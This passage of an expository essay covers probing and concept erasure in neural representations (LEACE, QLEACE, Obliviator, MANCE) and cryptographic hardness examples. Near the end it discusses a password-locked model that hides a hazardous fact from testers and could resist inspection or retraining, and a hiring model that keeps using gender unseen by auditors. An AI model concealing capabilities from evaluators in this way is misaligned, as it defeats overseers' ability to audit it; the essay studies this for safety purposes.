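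Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with labels for 45 parts of speech. In a control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Accuracy and description length gave opposite results at layer 0.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy: real labels | Accuracy: random labels | Description length: real labels | Description length: random labels |
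|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe did better on the random labels than on the real ones, but it needed far more data to do so. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe both the probe's weights and the labels, gave similar results. For layer 1, it gave 85 kbits for the real labels and 470 kbits for the random ones.

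Mutual information limits how many bits Alice can save on average by using the representations. A long description, like a low accuracy, may only mean that the probe was a poor choice. In the example with the secret list, a reader who solves linear equations needs 1 bit for each label that the earlier equations don't determine, for a total of 100 bits however many labels there are. A reader who knows that the list has exactly ten entries, and keeps track of all 17 trillion possibilities, needs at most 44 bits. A probe that never learns needs 1 bit for every label. The 44-bit reader does best by this measure but performs far more computation than the 100-bit reader.

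Description length also depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a probe on one representation has a constant loss of 0.5 bits per label, while a probe on another has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first hundred labels and zero after that. For a hundred labels, the totals are 50 and 100 bits, so the signal looks easier to extract from the first representation. For a thousand labels, the totals are 500 and 100 bits, so it looks easier to extract from the second.

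Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, avoid this by fixing the loss instead of the amount of data. Their ε sample complexity is the number of examples a probe needs to bring its loss down to a chosen level ε. Their surplus description length adds up the loss above ε as the probe sees more examples. With ε set at 0.1 bits, the second probe reaches the target after about a hundred examples, with a surplus description length of 90 bits, and the first never reaches it. The hospital would decide in advance how accurately a partner site would have to detect chest tubes for the leak to matter, then ask how many labelled patients the site would need to reach that accuracy.

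### Counting computation

Shannon's 1949 paper on secrecy defined the "work characteristic" of a cipher, W(N), as the average amount of work it takes to find the key from N letters of encrypted text. Shannon meant the work required by the best possible method, which is hard to measure because nobody may have thought of that method yet. An experiment can measure only the work a particular method takes, so the smallest amount found so far is an upper limit on the true value. In the example with the secret list, that limit fell from 17 trillion candidates to a table of 75 million groups and then to a little over a hundred equations, while the data stayed the same.

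Shannon suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. Cryptographers still work this way, and one problem they rely on is learning parity with noise, the search for a secret list when some of the labels are wrong.

Errors defeat Gaussian elimination because the method adds many equations together. Suppose each label is wrong with a probability of 10 percent. A sum of t equations is then right with probability

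½ + ½ × 0.8^t.

With a hundred unknowns, elimination typically combines about fifty equations to isolate each one, and a sum of fifty is right only 50.0007 percent of the time. A reader can instead search through the possible lists of coordinates. For a list of ten out of a hundred, around 300 noisy examples are enough to identify the right one, and checking all 17 trillion possibilities is still feasible. But if the list can have any length, a search over n coordinates must check 2^n lists, which is infeasible for a few hundred coordinates.

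The best known methods look for sums of only a few equations. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes one such algorithm, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. With a hundred coordinates, the reader could start by grouping the examples by their last 25 coordinates. Adding two examples from the same group cancels those 25 and leaves an equation in the other 75. After two more rounds, the reader has sums of eight examples that involve only the first 25 coordinates. Some of these sums involve just one coordinate, so each gives a direct vote on whether that coordinate is on the list. A sum of eight is right 58 percent of the time, and a majority of many such votes is nearly always right. The method needs enough examples to fill 2^25, or about 33 million, groups several times over.

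In general, this algorithm needs about 2^(n/log n) examples and similar time, up to constants in the exponent. Lyubashevsky's 2005 variant needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer, about 2^(n/log log n) steps. Kothari and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that these two algorithms were still the state of the art after more than twenty years. Their new algorithm has similar running times, but it solves the related problem of certifying that no list fits the data well.

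Failure to find a faster method is evidence that the problem is hard, but not proof. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) shows that a version with few errors is hard on average if certain problems about error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case, which is also an assumption. Such assumptions sometimes fail. For example, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. However, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer.

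### Secrecy against limited readers

A cipher can have an excellent work characteristic, meaning that finding the key takes enormous work, and still expose much of the message. For example, a program could encrypt the first half of a letter and leave the rest in plain text. Cryptographers therefore prefer a condition on the message itself. Under semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali introduced in 1982, whatever a fast reader can work out about a message from the encrypted text, they could work out almost as well without that text. "Fast" means that the reader's running time grows at most like some fixed power of the key's length. "Almost" allows an advantage that shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Removing the time limit and setting the allowed advantage to zero gives perfect secrecy.

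This definition avoids the problem that a fixed key causes for usable information. It considers every fast program, including those with hints built in, but the key is drawn at random after the program is chosen, so a program can contain the right key only by luck.

Pseudoentropy expresses a similar idea in bits. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby developed it in work published in 1999. A variable has at least k bits of pseudoentropy if no fast test can distinguish it from some other variable with k bits of true entropy. When the message of a million random bits is masked with a stream grown from a 128-bit seed, someone who sees the masked string has at most 128 bits of true uncertainty about the message. But if the generator is good, no fast test can tell the real message from a fresh random string of the same length, so the message has a million bits of pseudoentropy given the masked string.

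High pseudoentropy is a stronger condition than being hard to recover. Let X be a random string of n bits, and let f be a one-way permutation, a rearrangement of all such strings that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A reader who sees only f(X) cannot feasibly find X, but they can quickly rule out any wrong guess by applying f to it. X therefore has essentially no pseudoentropy given f(X). A signal in a model may likewise be hard to find but very easy to confirm, which matters if the reader already has a few guesses.

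### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combine description length with a time limit. They consider a random variable X, usually an entire dataset, and all programs P that describe a probability distribution for it. Within a time limit T, a program must be able both to generate samples and to compute the probability of any given string. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

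|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode X with its help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the first term for P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to them.

Both quantities have conditional versions that apply directly to a signal S and a representation R. H_T(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains about the signal, and S_T(S|R) is the length of the program that reads the signal from the representation. In the example with the secret list of ten, when the set of labelled examples is large, the best program contains the list, which adds about 44 bits to a fixed overhead, and the remaining uncertainty is zero. Unlike usable information, this definition counts the length of a key, but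 it still leaves out the search needed to find the key.

The main theorems concern observers limited to polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost as much time-bounded entropy as its length allows, and almost no epiplexity. If a generator stretches k random bits to n, its output has at most k bits of ordinary entropy, but the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly n − k bits. Computation can therefore create apparent randomness, just as decryption can create usable information. They also show that, for a one-way permutation f, predicting f(X) and then X leaves more total time-bounded entropy than predicting X and then f(X), although ordinary entropy is the same in both orders. Finally, they prove that if one-way functions exist, some variables have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with their length, which is very slow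 compared with the growth found in experiments on real data.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simple estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is closely related to the online description length of Voita and Titov. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher and counts the bits needed to transmit those samples. It is two to ten times slower and typically gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. The time limit in both methods covers training as well as prediction, so the estimates include some of the computation needed to find a good predictor.

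With these methods, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images, and over 99 percent of the information in the images looked random. Finzi and colleagues also trained models to predict the final board of a chess game before its moves. Epiplexity was higher than in the usual order, and the models were better at judging positions afterwards. More computation usually reveals more structure, but not always. In an experiment on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same simple rule, epiplexity first rose with the computing budget as the models learned patterns that served as shortcuts. It then dropped sharply once the models had enough computation to simulate the rule itself, which takes only a short program.

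Another of their experiments comes close to directly measuring how much computation recovery takes. It starts with a row of 32 random cells and applies an update rule called rule 30 four times. A language model sees the starting row with h cells removed and has to predict the result. The missing cells are the only source of uncertainty, so an ideal predictor should have a total loss of h bits. The models reached this loss, but the computation needed to train them grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were trying all 2^h ways of filling in the missing cells. This result covers only one method, training a transformer by gradient descent. Mathematicians also believe that rule 30 is hard to reverse but haven't proved it.

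## Erasure that holds only against some readers

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a chosen class of probes can no longer predict a signal from them. LEACE does this exactly for linear probes. Nonlinear probes can often still predict the signal afterwards, and erasers that target nonlinear probes have weaker guarantees or none.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, an early erasure method, in 2020. It trains a linear probe to predict the signal, then removes each activation's component along the direction the probe uses, so that the probe gives every input the same score. A new linear probe may still predict the signal using another direction, so the method repeats these steps until new probes do no better than guessing.

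Each round of nullspace projection also destroys any other information that lies along the directions it removes. *LEACE* reports a test on BERT, a language model from 2018, in which the signal was a word's part of speech, with 18 categories. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and a linear probe could still predict the part of speech better than guessing. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

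### Making the averages equal

LEACE rests on a theorem: linear probes do no better than a constant guess, under every convex loss, exactly when all the signal's groups have the same average activation. The two-coin example already showed why equal averages defeat a linear probe. For the converse, take a yes-or-no signal whose groups have average activations m₁ and m₀, and let p be the share of "yes" examples. The best constant guess is a probability of p every time. If we now let the probe's weights move away from zero, the slope of the average logistic loss at that starting point is

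p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁).

If the averages differ at all, this slope is not zero, and a small step in the direction of m₁ − m₀ lowers the linear probe's loss.

An eraser has to bring the averages together. Let μ be the average of all activations, let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and let δ = m₁ − m₀. For a yes-or-no signal, and if Σ has an inverse, LEACE's formula simplifies to

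r(x) = x − t(x) δ, with t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The number t(x) is the best linear prediction of the signal from x, apart from a shift and a change of scale. It averages 1 − p in the "yes" group and −p in the "no" group, so subtracting t(x) δ moves both groups' averages to μ. The formula doesn't use x's group label, so the eraser works on new, unlabelled activations.

LEACE's edit has the smallest average squared size of all successful edits that multiply x by a matrix and add a constant. Any successful edit must subtract all of x's covariance with the signal, and LEACE's does this by subtracting a multiple of t(x), the best linear prediction of the signal from x. Any other successful edit equals LEACE's plus an extra linear function of x that has no covariance with the signal. This extra part also has no covariance with t(x), because the prediction's error is uncorrelated with x.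 The cross terms therefore average to zero, and the other edit's average squared size is LEACE's plus that of the extra part. The same argument holds for any weighting of the coordinates, so LEACE's edit is the smallest under all of them.

A small example shows how LEACE differs from earlier methods. Let S and A again be independent fair coin flips, coded as ±1, and let the representation be (S, S + A). The average representations for S = 1 and S = −1 differ along (1, 1). LEACE subtracts (S, S) and leaves (0, A), an average squared change of 2. An orthogonal projection, which earlier erasers used, moves each point by the shortest route onto a fixed line and gives (−A/2, A/2), an average squared change of 2.5. LEACE changes the points less because it can use a different line that is closer to them on average. Both results depend only on A, which is independent of S, so both strictly erase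 S here.

LEACE does not change the original two-coin representation, (A, A × S). Both groups already have the same average, (0, 0), so there is no direction to remove. The representation meets LEACE's guarantee but still contains all of the bit S.

### What stronger readers still find

He and colleagues measured how much LEACE leaves behind in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "high cheekbones". They computed embeddings with four vision models, erased one label at a time and trained new probes to recover it. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the vision model.

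The linear probes did slightly better than guessing because the groups' averages are not exactly equal in new data. According to He and colleagues, the remaining squared difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples, so the guarantee is weakest for rare signals in large embeddings.

In the chest X-ray case, LEACE also hid useful information from linear models. Erasure lowered a linear probe's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, but a neural network's only from 0.918 to 0.897. The AUROC of the best attack on chest-tube status fell from 0.934 to 0.804. A partner site using a linear model for the permitted task would therefore lose more performance than an intruder using a neural network.

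Erasure can also fail against a reader who knows the diagnosis as well as the embedding. In the hospital's data, 88 percent of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. If an embedding's average depended only on the diagnosis, the average for tube images would therefore be closer to that for collapsed lungs than the average for the other images would be. Forcing the two averages to be equal creates or preserves a difference between tube and no-tube images with the same diagnosis, unless the eraser also removes the linear difference between diagnoses. He and colleagues prove that no linear eraser can avoid this choice when the signal and the task are associated. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still distinguish tube from no-tube images within a diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

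### When a later layer is the reader

Inside a neural network, the next reader of an erased activation is usually the next layer, and layers are nonlinear. In the two-coin example, with R₁ = A and R₂ = A × S,

S = |R₁ + R₂| − 1.

Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, one handling positive sums and the other negative sums. A linear probe that fails on R would read S perfectly from those two units.

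Even a second linear model can recover the erased signal if the first one chooses among several classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* gives an example structured like the two coins. A classifier has four classes, whose weights point to the corners (+1, +1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) and (+1, −1) respectively. It picks the class with the highest score, so its choice identifies the corner. Another linear model that receives only this choice can then output S = +1 for the first and third classes and −1 for the other two. This works because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though the scores themselves are linear in the activations.

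The paper tested this on BERT embeddings of short biographies, after removing gender with an eraser called RLACE. Adversarial linear classifiers, trained to reveal gender through their choice of class, did so almost perfectly with only four to eight classes. This result shows how much a linear classifier can leak, but an ordinary one may leak much less. In a separate test with two classes, ordinary profession classifiers leaked less than adversarial ones.

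The paper also proves that yes-or-no classifiers are safer when the two groups are equally common and no linear rule guesses the signal correctly more than ½ + ε of the time. Any linear yes-or-no classifier must then answer "yes" at rates that differ by at most 2ε between the groups, because otherwise its answers would be a better guess. But equal averages don't guarantee the second condition. In the two-coin example, a classifier that answers "yes" only at (+1, +1) does so for half the cases with S = +1 and none with S = −1. Its answer carries 0.31 bits about S, even though the representation meets LEACE's guarantee.

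Something similar may have happened in LEACE's test on biographies. A classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT embeddings, and the test compared how often it was right for women and for men in each profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But refitting the classifier to the erased embeddings brought the gap back to 0.158. LEACE equalises women's and men's average scores for each profession over all biographies, but the two groups' scores can still differ among people in the same profession, and so can how often each profession scores highest.

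To deal with later layers, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which runs a separate eraser before every block of layers. The erasers must be fitted in order, since each one changes the activations the next receives. In LLaMA 7B, a language model, scrubbing parts of speech raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on linear information about parts of speech. But each block is nonlinear, so it could compute S from the two coins inside its ReLU units and use the result before the next eraser runs. The paper leaves open whether a model trained under such erasers would learn to hide the signal in nonlinear form.

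### Erasing differences in spread

The theorem about averages extends to stronger readers. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that polynomial readers of degree N fail exactly when the average of every product of up to N coordinates is the same in every group. To stop a quadratic reader, an eraser has to equalise the groups' covariance matrices as well as their averages. The two-coin representation does not meet this condition, because R₁ × R₂ averages +1 in one group and −1 in the other.

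The quadratic eraser QLEACE applies a separate linear map and shift to each group, giving all groups the same average and covariance with the least total movement. The formula requires every group to vary in every direction, so it doesn't work for the two-coin example, where each group lies on a single line.

QLEACE also requires each example's group label as input, which can defeat its purpose. The data-processing inequality guarantees that an edit adds no information about the signal only if the edit is computed from the representation alone. An edit that also uses the signal as input can add information about it to the result. For example, suppose pixel brightness takes whole-number values and varies more in class A than in class B. To match the spreads, an eraser might shrink A's values by 10 percent and stretch B's by 10 percent. The possible values are then 0.9 apart in A and 1.1 apart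 in B, so a reader can identify the class from the spacing.

Quirke and Belrose tested their erasers on three sets of labelled images: CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers. The signal was the image's class, and the readers were image classifiers trained from scratch on the edited images. Quirke and Belrose measured how hard the class was to learn using Voita and Titov's online description length, which is larger when a network learns more slowly. These are the results for CIFAR-10 after standardising each pixel.

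| Network | Unedited images | After LEACE | After QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE slowed learning across Quirke and Belrose's main experiments, and making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 units did not help them recover. QLEACE slowed the simpler networks even more. With Swin and ConvNeXt, two modern designs, it worked only at first. After about 16 passes through the data, the loss suddenly dropped and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". They suggest that each class's own map distorts the range of possible pixel values in a recognisable way, and that the networks eventually learned to detect this distortion. QLEACE also backfired on CIFARNet with simple networks of two or three layers.

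A variant that applies one projection to every image cannot add information about the class, but it removes only some of the differences in spread. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it includes LEACE as a first step. Quirke and Belrose recommend caution with all their quadratic erasers and describe LEACE as a reliable way to make features harder to learn. LEACE made the classes harder to extract but did not fully erase them, since the networks still learned them with more data.

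### Aiming for every reader

Other researchers try to make the representation and the signal independent, which would stop readers of every kind. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n examples, their estimate is

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n².

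K lists the similarity between each pair of representations, L does the same for the signal, and H subtracts averages. The result is large if examples with similar representations tend to have the same signal. With a suitable measure of similarity, the exact HSIC (not a sample estimate) is zero only if the representation and the signal are independent.

Obliviator trains a small neural network to transform the representation so that its HSIC with the signal is low and its HSIC with a useful label is high. A second step selects functions of the output that keep useful information and have no measured covariance with the signal. The two steps repeat because doing everything at once gave worse results. Without a useful label, the method tries to preserve similarity to the original representation instead.

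Akbari and colleagues erased gender from biographies, and a race label based on dialect from two collections of tweets. With BERT embeddings, the best earlier methods left nonlinear readers 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing, while their method, Obliviator, brought them close to guessing. The amount of useful information lost depended on how strongly that information was tied to the erased signal. In one test on tweets, they erased race while trying to preserve whether the tweet was happy or sad, and stopped erasing when readers could identify race 55 percent of the time.

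| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

In the second row, only 20 percent of sad tweets were in African-American English, an imbalance that makes some loss unavoidable. If the test tweets are equally skewed and half of them are happy, then by the same reasoning as in the collapsed-lung example, no classifier on a strictly erased representation can exceed 70 percent accuracy. Obliviator fell well short of that limit, so it probably removed more information than it had to.

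A check by Akbari and colleagues shows that a probe can fail even when the signal remains. They first tried erasing the signal with a single deep network and no further rounds. Neural-network readers then did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, was right about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The erasure had left the signal in a form that made the networks hard to train.

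For the finished method, they therefore reported the highest accuracy among three training runs of a neural network and seven versions of the support vector machine. They also tried random forests and a deeper network, which could hardly fit its training examples. This is much stronger evidence than one failed probe, but it doesn't establish strict erasure. Obliviator adds no noise, so different biographies will usually still have different representations, and a reader with a table of every biography's representation could look up the gender. The tests support the narrower claim that the readers tested found no pattern that carries over to new biographies.

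### Small steps with MANCE++

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, focus on limiting damage to other information. They assume that natural activations occupy only a thin, curved region of the available space, and that an edit does less harm if it stays in that region. Their method trains a neural probe and finds, for each activation, the direction that changes the probe's prediction fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary, then moves the activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most.

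The tests on text covered 13 language models and three signals: gender, sycophancy and whether a response is safe. For each signal, Avitan and colleagues chose something the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender, and limited how much accuracy on it could fall. They then measured the gap between the accuracy of a newly trained neural probe and that of always guessing the most common answer. With a limit of three percentage points, the gap averaged 19 points after LEACE and 0.1 points after MANCE++, which met the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and signal. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ met the limit in 33 combinations and the gap averaged 1.7 points. A comparison method that took similar steps without staying near natural activations left a gap of 6 to 10 points.

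Information strongly correlated with the erased attribute was again the hardest to preserve. On CelebA, when the five attributes to preserve were the ones most correlated with the erased attribute, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for only 19 of 40 attributes. With a three-point limit, it did so for 34.

These results are less conclusive than they look. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues chose the best round using the same test scores that they report, which favours methods with many rounds. The final reader was a small neural network, a type that had failed to recover the signal after erasure by an early version of Obliviator, although a support vector machine succeeded. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the scores with one type of probe, which does not guarantee that the signal is unrecoverable. The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because one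 of their tables shows Obliviator meeting the one-point limit in 13 of the 39 combinations and another shows it doing so in all 39.

### Erasing the signal or something correlated with it

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that probes are unreliable for both removing and detecting a concept. A probe learns whatever helps it predict the label. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, a gender probe can use signs of nursing. An eraser built around that probe will then remove information about nursing and may miss other signs of gender. Nullspace projection is especially vulnerable because it removes whichever directions its probes use.

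LEACE equalises the groups' averages instead of training a probe, but those averages also reflect anything correlated with the signal. In the X-ray data, the average images with and without a tube differ partly because collapsed lungs look different from healthy ones. He and colleagues tried equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead. This raised the linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.731 to 0.865, while an attacker who knew the diagnosis detected tubes about as well as before (0.767 compared with 0.771). Much of what LEACE had removed was therefore information about the diagnosis. However, an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis detected tubes better than before (0.857 compared with 0.804), because the embeddings now revealed more clearly who had a collapsed lung and so who was likely to have a tube.

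Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the hospital meant to hide. If partner sites are supposed to learn the diagnosis, they will learn something about tubes from it anyway, and erasing within each diagnosis suits that goal better. If nobody should be able to guess who has a tube, sharing the diagnosis is itself part of the leak.

### The case for naming the readers

Defenders of linear erasure reply that they can prove a claim about a stated class of readers. Anyone with the data used to fit LEACE can calculate the groups' averages and confirm that no linear probe beats a constant guess on those data. There is no such simple check for a claim about all readers. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear reader while preserving everything else, unless the developers know in detail how the data arose. Erasing a signal seems at least as hard as finding it,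 and in the worst case the activations might hold the signal in encrypted form, so that an eraser unable to decrypt it couldn't identify what to remove.

The defenders also point to evidence that neural networks represent many concepts along linear directions. If so, a linear eraser may remove the form of the signal that the network uses, even if other forms remain. The scrubbing test on parts of speech fits this view, though parts of speech are a much broader signal than a person's address or a secret instruction.

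How useful the proof is depends on who chooses the reader. A company that uses erased embeddings only in its own linear scoring model knows that the average score is the same for both groups in the fitting data. A hospital that releases its embeddings can't stop a partner from training a neural network on them. In that case, He and colleagues recommend either a nonlinear eraser designed for the permitted task, which they do not provide, or protection outside the embeddings, such as access restrictions and data-use agreements.

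## The case that raising the cost is not removal

The argument that making a signal harder to recover does not remove it has four premises. Recovery gets easier over time, it may already be easy for some readers, usually nobody can prove that it is hard for the rest, and one reader who succeeds can share the result with the others.

### Recovery gets cheaper over time

Cheaper computers gradually lower the cost of recovering the signal. If the price of computation halves every two years, a recovery that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a million in twenty years and about a thousand in forty. A better extraction method can lower the cost much faster.

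A better attack can make a secret much easier to extract. This happened in 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how one of the AI company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations per second, that reduces the time from 585 years to under five minutes. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take 52 years to make the original attack cheaper by the same factor.

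HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to give the security that experts had expected. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real signatures at risk. Researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier standards contest, in an hour on a laptop.

A reader can copy protected data now and wait for a better method of extracting it. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries already do this with encrypted information. US agencies also announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the affected systems, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the methods the NSA told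 operators to track down that 256-bit elliptic curves, which commonly secure web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

Someone who copied an encrypted file or a model's weights five years ago can use every recovery method discovered since, and the owner can't add protection to that copy. So the relevant measure of difficulty is the least effort recovery will take at any time before the signal stops being sensitive.

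Those who defend making a signal harder to extract reply that a well-chosen hard problem can protect a secret for longer than it needs to be kept. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, became a US standard in 2001. Its 128-bit version scrambles a message by repeating the same step, called a round, ten times. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to speed up the best attacks on a weakened seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full ten-round version remains unbroken. Even the faster attacks assume that the key's owner will encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages per second.

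Designers can also leave a margin by making keys longer than they currently need to be. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so one bit offsets two years of cheaper computing in the example above. If an attack halves the effective length of a 256-bit key, as the one on HAWK roughly did, a reader still has 2^128 possibilities to try.

Some better methods make no practical difference. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, which are many-dimensional grids of points with extra algebraic regularity. Two US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, found that breaking even the smallest versions of these standards with the new algorithm would take far more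 than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible.

The new algorithm's advantage appears only when each structured block of the lattice gets much larger. Its running time then grows roughly like n^(log n) for a block of size n, far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The two standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding blocks. CIRG expected the attack to improve in the near future but concluded that it "falls far short" of breaking the standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in them and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

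These examples support relying on hardness that somebody designed and measured. A developer who trains a model until it stops stating a fact has not chosen a key length, and usually has no estimate of how much work it would take to recover the fact to compare with how long it will stay sensitive. Users of a cipher can also switch to a stronger one for future messages, and CIRG advises designing systems to make this quick, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't change the copies that other people hold.

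### Some readers may already have the key

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has proposed a thought experiment. Suppose a developer makes a model appear to forget a hazardous fact unless the prompt contains a password, and nobody without the password can extract the fact, even with full access to the weights. The fact is still in the weights, because anyone with the password can get it, but nobody could detect it by testing the model without the password.

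If the password is ten random lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities. A tester who tries a million of them has about one chance in 141 million of finding the right one. A model that had never learned the fact would give the same results, so a million failed attempts barely help the tester tell the two models apart.

Roger worries most about a developer who uses the same technique without adding a password. Testers would again fail to extract the fact, but they also failed on the first model, which certainly had it, so Roger would still fear that the fact was there. Similarly, if a medical test came back negative on a sample from an infected patient, further negative results from that test would not reassure anyone.

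How well such a model could resist inspection depends on how it stores the fact. If the weights hold the fact in readable form behind a switch that responds to the password, someone who can edit or retrain the weights can bypass the switch. To prevent this, the weights would have to hold the fact encrypted, with the password as the key. Roger considered it hopeless to make a model resist retraining by a well-resourced reader with full access, and therefore regarded retraining as a workable test for leftover facts. The test would stop working if developers managed to make models that resist retraining. The thought experiment also assumes that somebody installs the password on purpose, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a mechanism.

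The model itself can also have the key. In the example with the secret list of ten coordinates, a later layer's weights could encode the list.

Whether a remaining signal matters depends on why the developer wanted it removed. Suppose a company wants its hiring model to ignore applicants' gender. If later layers can still use gender but auditors can't detect it, the change has made things worse, because the model can discriminate as before and the auditors are less likely to notice. If the aim is only to keep a private address from the public, the address can remain in the model without harm as long as the model never outputs it.

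Owners often want information to be easy for some people to extract and hard for others. A hospital encrypts its records so that its doctors can read them and thieves can't, whereas erasing them would shut out both. Encryption works here because the hospital made the key and decides who gets it. The developer of a trained network may not know whether there is an easy way to extract a signal, and so can't say who knows it.

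### Failed attempts are weak evidence of hardness

No one has proved that any cipher with a short key is secure against every fast algorithm. Such a proof would establish P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. People therefore infer from failed attempts that recovery is hard, and the strength of that evidence depends on what they tried.

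Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes a puzzle that went unsolved for decades because people were looking for the wrong thing. Several elliptic curves in a US standard from 2000 were generated from published 160-bit numbers called seeds. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, which led to years of suspicion. The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them by hashing a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that is hard to trace back to the text. Amateur investigators looked into the story, and in 2023 Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

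*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an unreleased version of Claude without mentioning the sentence story, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started with the clock time in 1997 or 1998, and not from a sentence.

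A 160-bit seed could be any of about 10^48 numbers, but one generated from a clock time within a two-year period could be only one of about 63 million, one for each second. Anyone who suspected a clock and the right generator could have tried them all on an ordinary computer. Someone who kept hashing sentences would never have succeeded, and a thousand such failures would have been no evidence that the seed didn't come from a clock. The recovery revealed no weakness in the curves, and Valsorda considers it a reason for more confidence in them.

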